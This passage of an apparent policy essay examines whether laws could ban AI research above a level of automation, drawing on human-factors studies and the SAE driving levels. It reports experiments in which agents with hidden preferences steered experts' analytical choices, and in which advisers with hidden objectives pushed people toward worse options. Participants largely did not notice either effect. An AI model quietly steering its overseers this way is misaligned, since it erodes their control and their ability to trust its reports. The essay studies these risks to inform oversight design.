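| One-sentence goal | 7 | 7 | 1 | 10 | Decision: 4 if the summary recommends the next goal |
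| Veto window | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | Analysis: 10 if the manager never opens the batch |
| Self-succession | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Decision: 7 to 9 if the system reports the promotion |

The decision scores for code suggestions and the veto window are firm, because they follow from approval rules that the laboratory set beforehand. The action scores of 10 are also firm, since the machine does every step of those rounds. Every score in the acquisition and analysis columns is a judgement call. For example, the one-sentence goal scores 7 for acquisition on the assumption that the summary leaves out some results. If the summary attached every result and the researcher read them all, 4 would be fairer.

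### Four numbers and one answer

A ban must either cover a system or not, so a legislature that used these profiles would need a rule for getting one answer from four levels. If it banned anything above level 5, the last level at which the machine waits for approval, it could apply that limit to the highest of the four levels, the lowest, the average, or the decision stage alone.

| Case | Highest | Lowest | Average | Decision only |
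|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 5, allowed | 4, allowed | 4.25, allowed | 5, allowed |
| Settings search | 10, banned | 4, allowed | 7, banned | 4, allowed |
| One-sentence goal | 10, banned | 1, allowed | 6.25, banned | 1, allowed |
| Veto window | 10, banned | 6, banned | 7.5, banned | 6, banned |
| Self-succession | 10, banned | 10, banned | 10, banned | 10, banned |

Whether the settings search and the one-sentence goal are banned depends on the rule. A rule that uses the highest of the four stage scores bans the search, which few people would call dangerous, because a computer runs all the trials. That rule also comes close to banning everything. If the training run counts as part of the action in the code-suggestion case, that case also scores 10, and a researcher who accepts suggestions one line at a time is breaking the law.

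Using the lowest number gives more sensible results on these facts, but a laboratory could easily exploit it. If the developer of the self-succession system paid an engineer to collect the test results by hand and changed nothing else, the profile would become 1, 10, 10 and 10, and the arrangement would be legal.

With an average, the engineer's pointless work would lower the score only to 7.75. But averages let human effort at a harmless stage make up for its absence at a critical one. They are also sensitive to small disagreements. If the limit were 7 instead of 5, the settings search would be legal at exactly 7 and the veto window illegal at 7.5. An inspector who gave the search 4 for analysis would lower its average to 6.25, the same as that of an agent that spends a week on experiments of its own design.

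Grading only the decision stage comes closest to the concern behind the proposed bans, and an inspector can check much of the grade from the approval rules. But this method gives the one-sentence goal a score of 1, because the researcher picks the next goal herself, however little she knows about the week's work. Many of the data-analysis tools in the 2025 survey left users in a similar position. They automated the entire analysis and let users only accept or reject a recommendation, which is level 4.

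An experiment by Kaber and Endsley gives another reason to doubt that the selecting stage matters most. Thirty university students played a game in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, with help from a computer at each of the ten levels in the taxonomy. Performance depended significantly on who generated the options and who implemented them, but not on who selected among them. The students were trying to score points and had no reason to watch for a computer working against them, so the result is only weak evidence about safety. Still, a law that graded only selection would grade the function that mattered least to performance in this experiment.

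None of these rules bans the one-sentence goal and allows the settings search. The search scores at least as high as the one-sentence goal at every stage (7 and 7, 7 and 7, 4 and 1, 10 and 10), so any rule that gets stricter as automation increases must ban the search if it bans the one-sentence goal. If an inspector gave the search 4 for analysis, a limit on automated analysis could separate the two cases. The legality of a routine technique might therefore depend on whether ranking a thousand scores counts as calculation or as drawing a conclusion. Intuitively, the cases differ because the search program can vary only a few settings, while the agent given the one-sentence goal can try almost anything. Neither the four-stage model nor Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy measures how wide the machine's choice is.

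The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has already reduced the four stages to a single level for each AI application. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA had based its classification of the lowest level on the four-stage model. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Level 1 corresponded to acquiring and analysing information, and Levels 2 and 3 to deciding and acting. EASA has since described a Level 0 for AI that supports acquisition and analysis with no link to decisions. The level therefore depends largely on which stages the AI takes part in. This is simpler than a profile, but it would put nearly every research agent in Levels 2 and 3, since agents write and run code. Coarse levels are workable for EASA because it uses them to set objectives for manufacturers seeking approval, who can settle borderline cases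 in discussion with the agency.

### What session records can show

To enforce a limit on any stage, an inspector would need records of who did what. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) attempts to extract that information from logs of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. A Claude model, used as a classifier, read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take or when the work is finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to edit. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

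Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took after each prompt, which requires no judgement about who made the decisions. The average was around 10. It was about 8 where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The two measures are related as expected, which is some evidence that the classifier detects a real difference. Some sessions were much more independent than these averages suggest. Claude took more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions, and more than 500 in about 1 in 2,300.

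These figures would be weak evidence in court. The classifier counts decisions without weighting them by importance, so a user could make seven of ten planning decisions while Claude made the three that shaped the project. Planning and execution correspond only loosely to deciding and acting, and the shares don't show who gathered or interpreted the information.

The classifier is also hard to check. Anthropic was able to verify some simpler labels, for example by confirming that over 90% of the sessions labelled as changing code did change code, but there is no automatic record of who made a decision. For its classifiers in general, Anthropic reports agreement with a stronger reference model on "the majority of sessions", and warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. That is good enough for studying trends across 400,000 sessions, but not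 for convicting one laboratory.

The study also leaves out Claude Code running inside automated pipelines, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Most unattended research would happen there. The users come from many occupations, so the shares don't describe how people work in AI laboratories.

Approvals are easier to observe than decisions, but they are a poor measure of how closely people are watching. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. A law that counted approvals would class experienced users as less involved than beginners,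 which may be wrong. Users can also change the approval setting from one session to the next, so a laboratory's level of automation could change several times a day.

A laboratory's internal records would be more complete than what Anthropic can see of its customers' work. Version histories record who wrote and merged each change, approval logs record who authorised it and when, and file-access logs give some idea of what people opened. Analysis leaves the least trace, because a researcher who studies a chart for an hour may produce the same record as one who opens it and ignores it. But analysis was also the stage that could have distinguished the one-sentence goal from the settings search.

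### More detail and more disagreement

The case for a profile is that it describes research better than one number does. Two inspectors who rated the same week of work 1 and 9 might agree that the agent ran every experiment and the researcher chose the next goal, and disagree only about who interpreted the results. A court could settle that narrower question more easily, and the laboratory would know which part of its process to change.

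But four grades also give inspectors four chances to disagree. If two inspectors agree on each stage 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four grades only 66% of the time. If they agree on each stage 80% of the time, that falls to 41%. In practice the disagreements probably cluster, since an inspector who is strict about one stage may be strict about the others, and many would not affect the verdict. A rule that used the highest grade would be especially vulnerable to disagreement, because one inspector could change the outcome by raising any of the four.

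Inspectors could also disagree about which stage a task belongs to. An agent that condenses fifty experiments into a one-page summary has filtered the data, interpreted them, and perhaps narrowed the options for what to do next. One inspector could classify the summary as information acquisition and another as decision selection, and both could cite the 2000 paper.

A laboratory could use the same ambiguity to move work out of whichever stage the law restricts. Suppose the law limits only decisions. An agent investigates ten directions and reports that one improved the model by four points while the other nine failed. It makes no recommendation, so the researcher's choice of the next goal is still at level 1, even though she has only one sensible option given the report.

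## What experiments show about levels, and the dispute over their value

A ban on research above some level of automation assumes that people who work below that level are better at noticing trouble and stopping it. Human-factors researchers have tested versions of this assumption since the 1990s, mostly with people operating simulated machines. In 2026 Anthropic ran an experiment closer to AI research, in which professional analysts made judgement calls with an agent's help.

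### Losing track of an automated task

People who hand a task to a machine tend to lose track of it, and may be slow or clumsy when the machine fails and they have to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Aviation supplied many of the early examples. Lecture slides from SA Technologies, a company founded by Mica Endsley, list the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Its crew were in command throughout, and the crash possibly happened because they entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

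Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this problem with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The experiment had five levels of automation. At the lowest, participants decided alone. At the next three, the system made recommendations, acted with the participant's consent, or acted unless the participant vetoed it. At the highest, it decided and acted by itself. The system then failed, and participants had to decide without it. The three middle levels match levels 4, 5 and 6 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, and a legislature would probably want to draw its line in that range.

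Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Participants with more automation took in the facts on the screen about as well as those who worked alone, but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from working through the information to passively receiving it. A researcher could therefore watch an agent attentively, and satisfy an inspector who checks that she did, without understanding enough to step in. But slow decisions matter more in a cockpit than in a laboratory where she can take a day to work out what went wrong.

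*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that players in Endsley and Kaber's game with the coloured boxes recovered worst from a computer failure if the computer had been implementing the choices. Players had a lighter workload and better situation awareness when the computer selected among the options. Most proposals for AI research would instead leave the choices to people and the implementation to machines. A game played by students is weak evidence about scientists, but it does not support the idea that people stay alert because they make the choices.

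### Eighteen experiments combined

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. They merged the stages and levels of the four-stage model into one ranking, the degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it automates a later stage, or automates the same stage more fully. A higher degree of automation improved performance when the automation worked and, less consistently, reduced workload. But it also reduced situation awareness, and it made performance worse when the automation failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

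The drawbacks of automation were most likely to appear when it moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A display that shows an air traffic controller two aircraft on converging paths leaves her to work out what to do. If it also tells her which aircraft to turn, she can skip that work, so she may not have considered the alternatives when the advice is wrong.

That boundary, where the experiments found the drawbacks of automation, is a poor place for a legal line. It comes well before the step from approval to veto, and both the code suggestions and the settings search are past it, so a law with its threshold there would regulate autocomplete. The meta-analysis also summarised the experiments by statistical significance, so it is better evidence that the drawbacks exist than of how large they are.

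Onnasch and colleagues concluded that designers have to choose between gains in routine work and preserving people's awareness and manual skill. AI companies have a strong incentive to choose the gains in routine work. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

### Operators in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019).

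Several differences between the two settings could explain this. Participants in laboratory experiments usually learn the task shortly before the test, while operators have trained for years and can often infer the state of the plant from displays that the automation doesn't control. Operators also work in crews, so one member may notice what another misses. Laboratory automation often works perfectly until it stops altogether, whereas a real plant is more likely to have a partial fault that operators know from training.

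The result may also reflect the study's design more than the operators' behavior. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study was "no proper test" of the lumberjack effect. The effect concerns what happens when automation fails, so a test needs failures that someone who had lost track of the situation would handle badly. Licensed operators are also scarce, which tends to keep studies small, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

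Like the control-room operators, researchers in AI laboratories are experts with plenty of information besides what the automation gives them. But the operators supervise equipment whose design they have studied and which does much the same thing every day. An AI agent may approach each problem differently and make mistakes no one has seen before. It would therefore be risky to assume that expertise protects researchers as well as it seems to have protected the operators.

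### The case against levels, and the replies

Human-factors specialists had been arguing about the value of levels for years before the control-room paper, and the critics objected to different premises.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objected to giving a whole system one level. Its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The board had reviewed many of the department's studies of levels and found them of little help to designers because they focused on the computer rather than on how it and its operator worked together. Levels also suggested that a vehicle could operate at one setting for an entire mission, although a drone might need close control when it is over a target and almost none on the way there. The board wanted designers to specify, for each mission phase and each rank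 in the chain of command, which decisions belong to people and which to computers, and to make the trade-offs visible.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, denied that autonomy is a single quantity. They separated self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The Beijing statement blurs a closely related distinction, between capability and autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues also listed as myths the ideas that levels give a useful scientific basis for planning development and that a machine simply substitutes for a person at a task. When a machine takes over some of the work, the rest of the work changes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. As agents produced more than employees could read, the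 employees took up "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. None of the standard scales records this work, though it may be what keeps people in control.

The debate peaked in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation, along with replies from other specialists. Kaber thought the frameworks were better at describing how to divide work than at predicting how people would behave, and he wanted models that could predict behavior. Jamieson and Skraaning went further, asking in their title whether to consider "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". They thought designers had little reason to rely on the models, which had not been shown to predict performance in work as complex as running a power plant.

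Wickens, who co-wrote both the four-stage model and the meta-analysis, defended the framework in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, largely on the record of its predictions. It predicts that more automation will help in routine operation and hurt when something fails, and the experiments, taken together, support this. A framework can be useful to designers without predicting every result in every industry, and a failure to find the trade-off in control rooms would narrow the claim without refuting it elsewhere. Wickens's argument also does not depend on the numbers being exact quantities, because the degree of automation is only a ranking.

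Endsley's reply, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*, addresses the complaint that levels are no use to designers. Anyone who builds an automated system has to decide what the machine will do and what people will do, whatever they call that decision, and the experiments show that it affects how well people understand the system. In Endsley's 2017 model of human oversight, the level is one design choice among several. Another is whether the level changes over time, which partly answers the Defense Science Board's point about missions. A third is the granularity of control, meaning how detailed a person's instructions are, from operating the machine by hand to giving it only a goal.

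Granularity comes close to capturing the difference between the settings search and the one-sentence goal, a difference the stages and levels missed. This helps the designers' case more than the legislature's, because it means a level has to be read together with other facts about the system.

The evidence favors the defenders' claim that more automation tends to reduce people's awareness somewhat, at least in laboratory tasks. That tendency is enough for a designer, who can still adjust the level after testing. But a ban would punish a particular laboratory for exceeding a particular level, and neither Wickens nor Endsley argued that a given level guarantees a given amount of human control.

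### An agent with a hidden preference

The experiments so far measured how people cope when a machine breaks down. An AI agent that does research could cause problems even when it works normally, by steering the people who are supposed to direct it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic paper of October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts follow an agent when a question has more than one reasonable answer.

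One experiment involved 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing caused another. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that was deciding whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or close it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

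Before the final recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. They chose whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, whether to compare the farms' adjusted results or their changes over time, which farms the estimate should cover, and how to weight the data (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, without distorting data, and to give way if the evidence clearly went against it.

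The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four methodological decisions. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time, because of the coin. The 86% rate is therefore consistent with the agent settling about 72% of the decisions and the other 28% splitting evenly. The paper's main estimate, the effect of the agent's preference on the chance that an analyst chose a given option, is also 72 percentage points. The agreement rate varied little between decisions; Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports 92% for the measure of productivity and 81% for the choice of farms.

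The researchers registered four estimates in advance, although, as KIberblick notes, they filed the plan after the first 17 participants had started.

| What the agent's preference affected | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option the analyst chose on the four decisions of method | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Whether an analyst who had already taken a side switched | 53 | below 0.001 |
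| The final policy recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Whether the analyst recommended a policy that conflicted with her own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

The second row suggests that the agent influenced analysts who already had an opinion as well as those who had none. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

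The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. Of the analysts whose agent favoured extending the service, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% of the others. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that the p-value of 0.069 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would roughly double it. When they made their recommendations, the analysts had their own figure to rely on, and the cooperative's board had said it wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

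But the agent had already influenced how they calculated the number. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences that the coin gave the agent on the earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could apply the board's threshold independently and still reach the conclusion that the coin flips had made likely. This supports the earlier worry that if a law reserves only the most important decision for a person, agents could shape the evidence before that person sees it.

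Afterwards, more than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

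### How much the 86% can support

The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, and they used only one task, so the figure in ordinary work may be lower. TecnoAndroid also argues that an analyst who follows a sound and convincing argument has not given up her independence. That is fair for each decision taken alone, since neither option was wrong, but over a whole analysis a series of defensible choices could lead to opposite policies. An agent trying to steer a research project undetected would presumably look for decisions where more than one option is defensible.

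The experiment therefore doesn't show that experts would follow an agent into an obvious mistake. Other research suggests that AI can steer people towards clearly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary financial and emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly 5 to 8 times, and at least three-quarters of the participants still called them helpful. The participants were members of the public and had no data to check the advice against.

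Much simpler tools have misled experts too. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another study, a manipulated listing price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement. The analysts' accounts of their work look similar to the estate agents'.

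These results don't show that working without AI is safer. In Anthropic's experiment, 11 analysts chose to work without an agent, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who had one. Mediafax notes that the two groups are not comparable, because those who worked alone had less experience on average. Still, a rule that pushed analysts down to level 1 could easily replace a hidden influence with ordinary mistakes.

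### The same level with different amounts of control

Every methodological decision in the Anthropic experiment was at level 4 of the ten-level scale, as worded in 2000, because the agent suggested one option and the analyst was free to choose the other. The level is the same whether the analyst thought through both options or accepted the agent's argument without scrutiny.

The researchers' two suggested remedies would affect the grade differently. If the agent gave the strongest case for both options, it would no longer be recommending one, and the level would fall to 2 or 3. If it asked for the analyst's view before offering its own, the level would stay at 4, although she might think harder. Judging by how many analysts switched sides, asking first would not be enough by itself.

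A similar difference can arise with code suggestions. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered comprehension test scores, except when developers used it for explanations instead of delegating the work. A researcher who asks why each suggested line works and one who accepts them all are both at level 5, but the first is much more likely to notice a bad line.

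The amount of work agents produce also matters. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. An approval rule that worked well in January could become a formality by June because the agents were producing more, even if the level of automation had not changed.

Testing the people who are supposed to have control is a more direct way to measure it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a precedent for their planted-flaw tests at American airports, where the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since reviewers may pay more attention if they suspect a test. AI companies have begun to allow tests of this kind on their automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues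 know of no published test of the human reviewers behind them. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a person who must approve an agent's changes catches more problems than a person who can only veto them.

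## The SAE driving levels and what happened when law adopted them

Lawmakers have relied on a numbered scale of automation most heavily for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published the scale as standard J3016 in January 2014. SAE took most of it from a 2013 study by a German government institute on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added a top level for cars that can drive anywhere. The US Department of Transportation then used the levels in its policy on automated vehicles, which, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, made J3016 the de facto global standard.

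### Six levels from five questions

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, since one car may have cruise control at Level 1 and a parking system at Level 4.

The levels depend on a few definitions. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time in traffic, including steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not deciding whether, when and where to travel. The operational design domain is the conditions the maker designed a driving automation feature for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. Fallback is the response when the feature fails or is about to leave that domain. Either a person takes over, or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition",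 a stable stop such as parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

Five yes-or-no questions then settle the level.

| Question about the feature | Level if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does it control steering or speed on a sustained basis? | 0 |
| Does it control both at once? | 1 |
| Does it also watch the road and respond to events? | 2 |
| Does it also handle the fallback? | 3 |
| Can it drive wherever a typically skilled person could? | 4 |

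A feature with five yes answers is at Level 5. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3 she can look away, but she must take over when the car asks her to or when something obviously goes wrong, such as a burst tyre. At Level 4 nobody has to respond. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses the Waymo robotaxi as the everyday example, because it drives itself but only under limited conditions.

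The word "sustained" excludes some systems that most people would call automatic. Emergency braking is at Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a set speed regardless of what happens on the road ahead.

J3016 rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. It also describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name different arrangements and do not rank them by merit or sophistication. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to build. A law that treats a higher level as more dangerous would be using the scale in a way J3016 disclaims.

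In September 2026, SAE International replaced this edition with *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which gives the levels longer descriptions. "Partial driving automation", for example, becomes driver support for steering and speed, with "continual driver supervision necessary". SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, so a legislator who copied them from the summary would not be adopting SAE's definitions.

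### Classification by the maker's intention

The manufacturer assigns the level. SAE International explains in the 2021 edition that no set of tests could conclusively verify it, because the level expresses what the manufacturer intends the feature and the person to do. Someone watching a car drive smoothly from outside can't tell whether the manufacturer expects a person to be watching the road.

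The roles stay fixed even when people neglect them. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature drives is still the "fallback-ready user", the person who must take over, and the feature is still Level 3. The scope of SAE International's 2026 edition keeps the principle that a role depends on the design and not necessarily on what anyone actually does.

If a legal duty depends on design intent, companies have excellent notice of it, because they know their own intentions before they sell anything. Inspectors who read the same design documents should also agree fairly often. The weakness is that a company could evade its duties, because it is the main source of evidence about the level that determines them.

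The 2021 version of J3016 does rule out one obvious way to claim a lower level. Prototypes usually have a test driver who watches the road and intervenes, so from outside they look like Level 2. Under J3016, it is "incorrect" to classify a Level 4 feature as Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it during trials. The level depends on the design intent for the production version.

SAE J3016 describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". The standard imposes no requirements, and a feature is not unsafe or non-compliant merely because it misses the definition of Level 4. But one of the standard's stated purposes is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the chair of the responsible committee said he wanted to keep J3016 at a "Constitution"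 level and let other groups write the detail. The 2021 edition of J3016 noted that some state laws already used "autonomous" for roughly Level 3 and above.

### American rules that use the levels

California uses the SAE levels to decide which companies need a permit to test cars on public roads. A 2012 statute defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without active control or monitoring by a person. In testing rules that took effect in 2018, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tied its definition to SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company testing a car at these levels needs a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or its equivalent. It must also report collisions and file a yearly report of each time the self-driving system disengaged. These requirements don't apply to tests of Level 2 features.

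The 2018 rules incorporated the September 2016 edition of J3016. Because the rules name an edition, a court does not have to choose between versions, as it would with "the Sheridan scale". But the reference stays the same when J3016 is revised, so an engineer and a regulator can work from different wordings until somebody amends the rule.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, gave the levels a smaller role, using them to set crash-reporting duties. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving cars at Level 2 or above. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes at any of these levels. For Levels 3 to 5, they must also report crashes whose only serious consequence was that a car needed towing, and send monthly reports on lesser crashes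 with more than $1,000 of damage.

The order counts a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so handing back control at the last moment doesn't keep the crash out of the statistics. A company also gains less by choosing Level 2 under the order than in California, because it has to file reports either way.

### Tesla and the Level 2 classification

Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving that steers, brakes, changes lanes and takes turns on city streets. The driver has to supervise it, and Tesla classifies it as Level 2. Tesla therefore did not apply California's testing rules to early versions that customers could use on the state's public roads.

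William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, challenged the classification in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* (2022), arguing that the feature was by design a Level 4 system under test. Tesla had told buyers since 2016 that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, repeatedly predicted that they would soon drive themselves. In Widen and Koopman's view, customers were acting as test drivers without the training that a separate SAE standard recommends, and their supervision could not lower the level, for the same reason J3016 gives about prototypes.

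Tesla relies on the same standard. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, its lawyers said the city-streets feature could not recognise or respond to some events, including road debris and emergency vehicles. They also said they expected the final release to remain at Level 2. If so, the driver does part of the driving task by design. The company has consistently told drivers to keep watching the road and stay ready to take over.

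The two sides disagree about which design counts. If each software release is a separate feature, Tesla has a good case, because no release so far was meant to drive customers' cars unsupervised. If the releases are stages of one product, Musk's promises are strong evidence that its intended level is 4. J3016 refers to a feature's "production design intent", which suits a car that a company finishes and then sells. The phrase is much less helpful for products that are still being developed while on sale, as research agents are.

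The classification fits the danger poorly. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz needed a California permit to offer a Level 3 feature that worked at up to 40 miles an hour, in daylight, on certain highways, while Tesla needed no such permit for a feature that drove through city intersections. Mercedes faced more rules because it had accepted more responsibility for what its car did.

The DMV at first accepted Tesla's classification, then told the company in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. That July it brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers, but delayed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars so that the company could change its wording. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. A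 separate state law, in force since 2023, forbids carmakers to name or market a partial automation feature in a way that suggests the car is autonomous.

NHTSA used its general powers over defects, which apply at every level. Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving in February 2023, and about 2 million in December 2023 over weak safeguards against driver inattention in its older Autopilot system. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million cars after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Private lawsuits did not depend on the level either. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot.

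None of these actions reclassified the system. The regulators had more success with rules that did not require proof of Tesla's intent. Tesla uses both classifications. Since it began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it has reported that service's crashes to NHTSA as automated driving system crashes, while customers' cars with closely related software remain at Level 2.

### Germany, China and Britain

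Germany's Road Traffic Act specifies what a system must be able to do and does not use the SAE numbers. Its 2017 amendments cover "highly or fully automated" driving, which corresponds roughly to Level 3. The system must recognise when the driver needs to take over and give her enough warning. She may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration in the system description that the car meets these conditions, so German law also starts from the manufacturer's description but makes the manufacturer answerable for it.

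Further amendments in 2021 allow driverless cars in approved operating areas with a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres the system proposes. The federal vehicle authority must approve the car, and the authority designated under state law must approve the area. An operating area is much like J3016's design domain, except that a public body must approve it.

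China regulates both sides of the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. In August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes it as one of a pair, with the Level 2 standard taking effect in January 2027 and the standard for Levels 3 and 4 in July 2027. Carmakers used to deny responsibility after accidents by arguing that the feature was only an assistant and the driver had not paid attention. They will now bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4.

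The Chinese rules respond to companies advertising "L2.9 smart driving", a fractional level that J3016 does not recognize. The label had most of Level 3's appeal to buyers without its duties. City News Service reports that some cars tested drivers' attention by sensing small pulls on the steering wheel, and that drivers evaded the test by hanging objects on the wheel. Mandatory rules for Level 2 reduce what a company gains by staying below Level 3, but the choice of level still determines who pays after a crash.

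Britain rejected the levels as a legal test. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that advise on law reform, regarded the SAE levels as useful to engineers but not designed for allocating legal responsibility. The law needs one boundary, between helping a driver and replacing her. A manufacturer's description of its intentions cannot establish whether a car is safe when nobody watches the road, so the commissions recommended a new scheme in which a public authority would decide.

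Level 3 was particularly difficult because, under J3016, the fallback-ready user should notice some obvious failures without an alert. The Commissions doubted that the law should rely on someone it had allowed to stop monitoring, and proposed requiring the user to respond only to a clear and timely demand to take over.

Parliament largely adopted the scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. The designer's intention is still part of the test, but the government must also be satisfied that the car can do what the designer intended. Once the government authorises a car, a named company is responsible for how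 it drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from most driving offences while the feature is on.

Companies can also evade the British test. A company that never seeks authorisation can keep selling its feature as driver assistance, and the person behind the wheel remains legally the driver. The Act makes this less attractive by restricting how companies may market unauthorised features. Nobody knows yet how well this will work, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

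### The same questions asked of research

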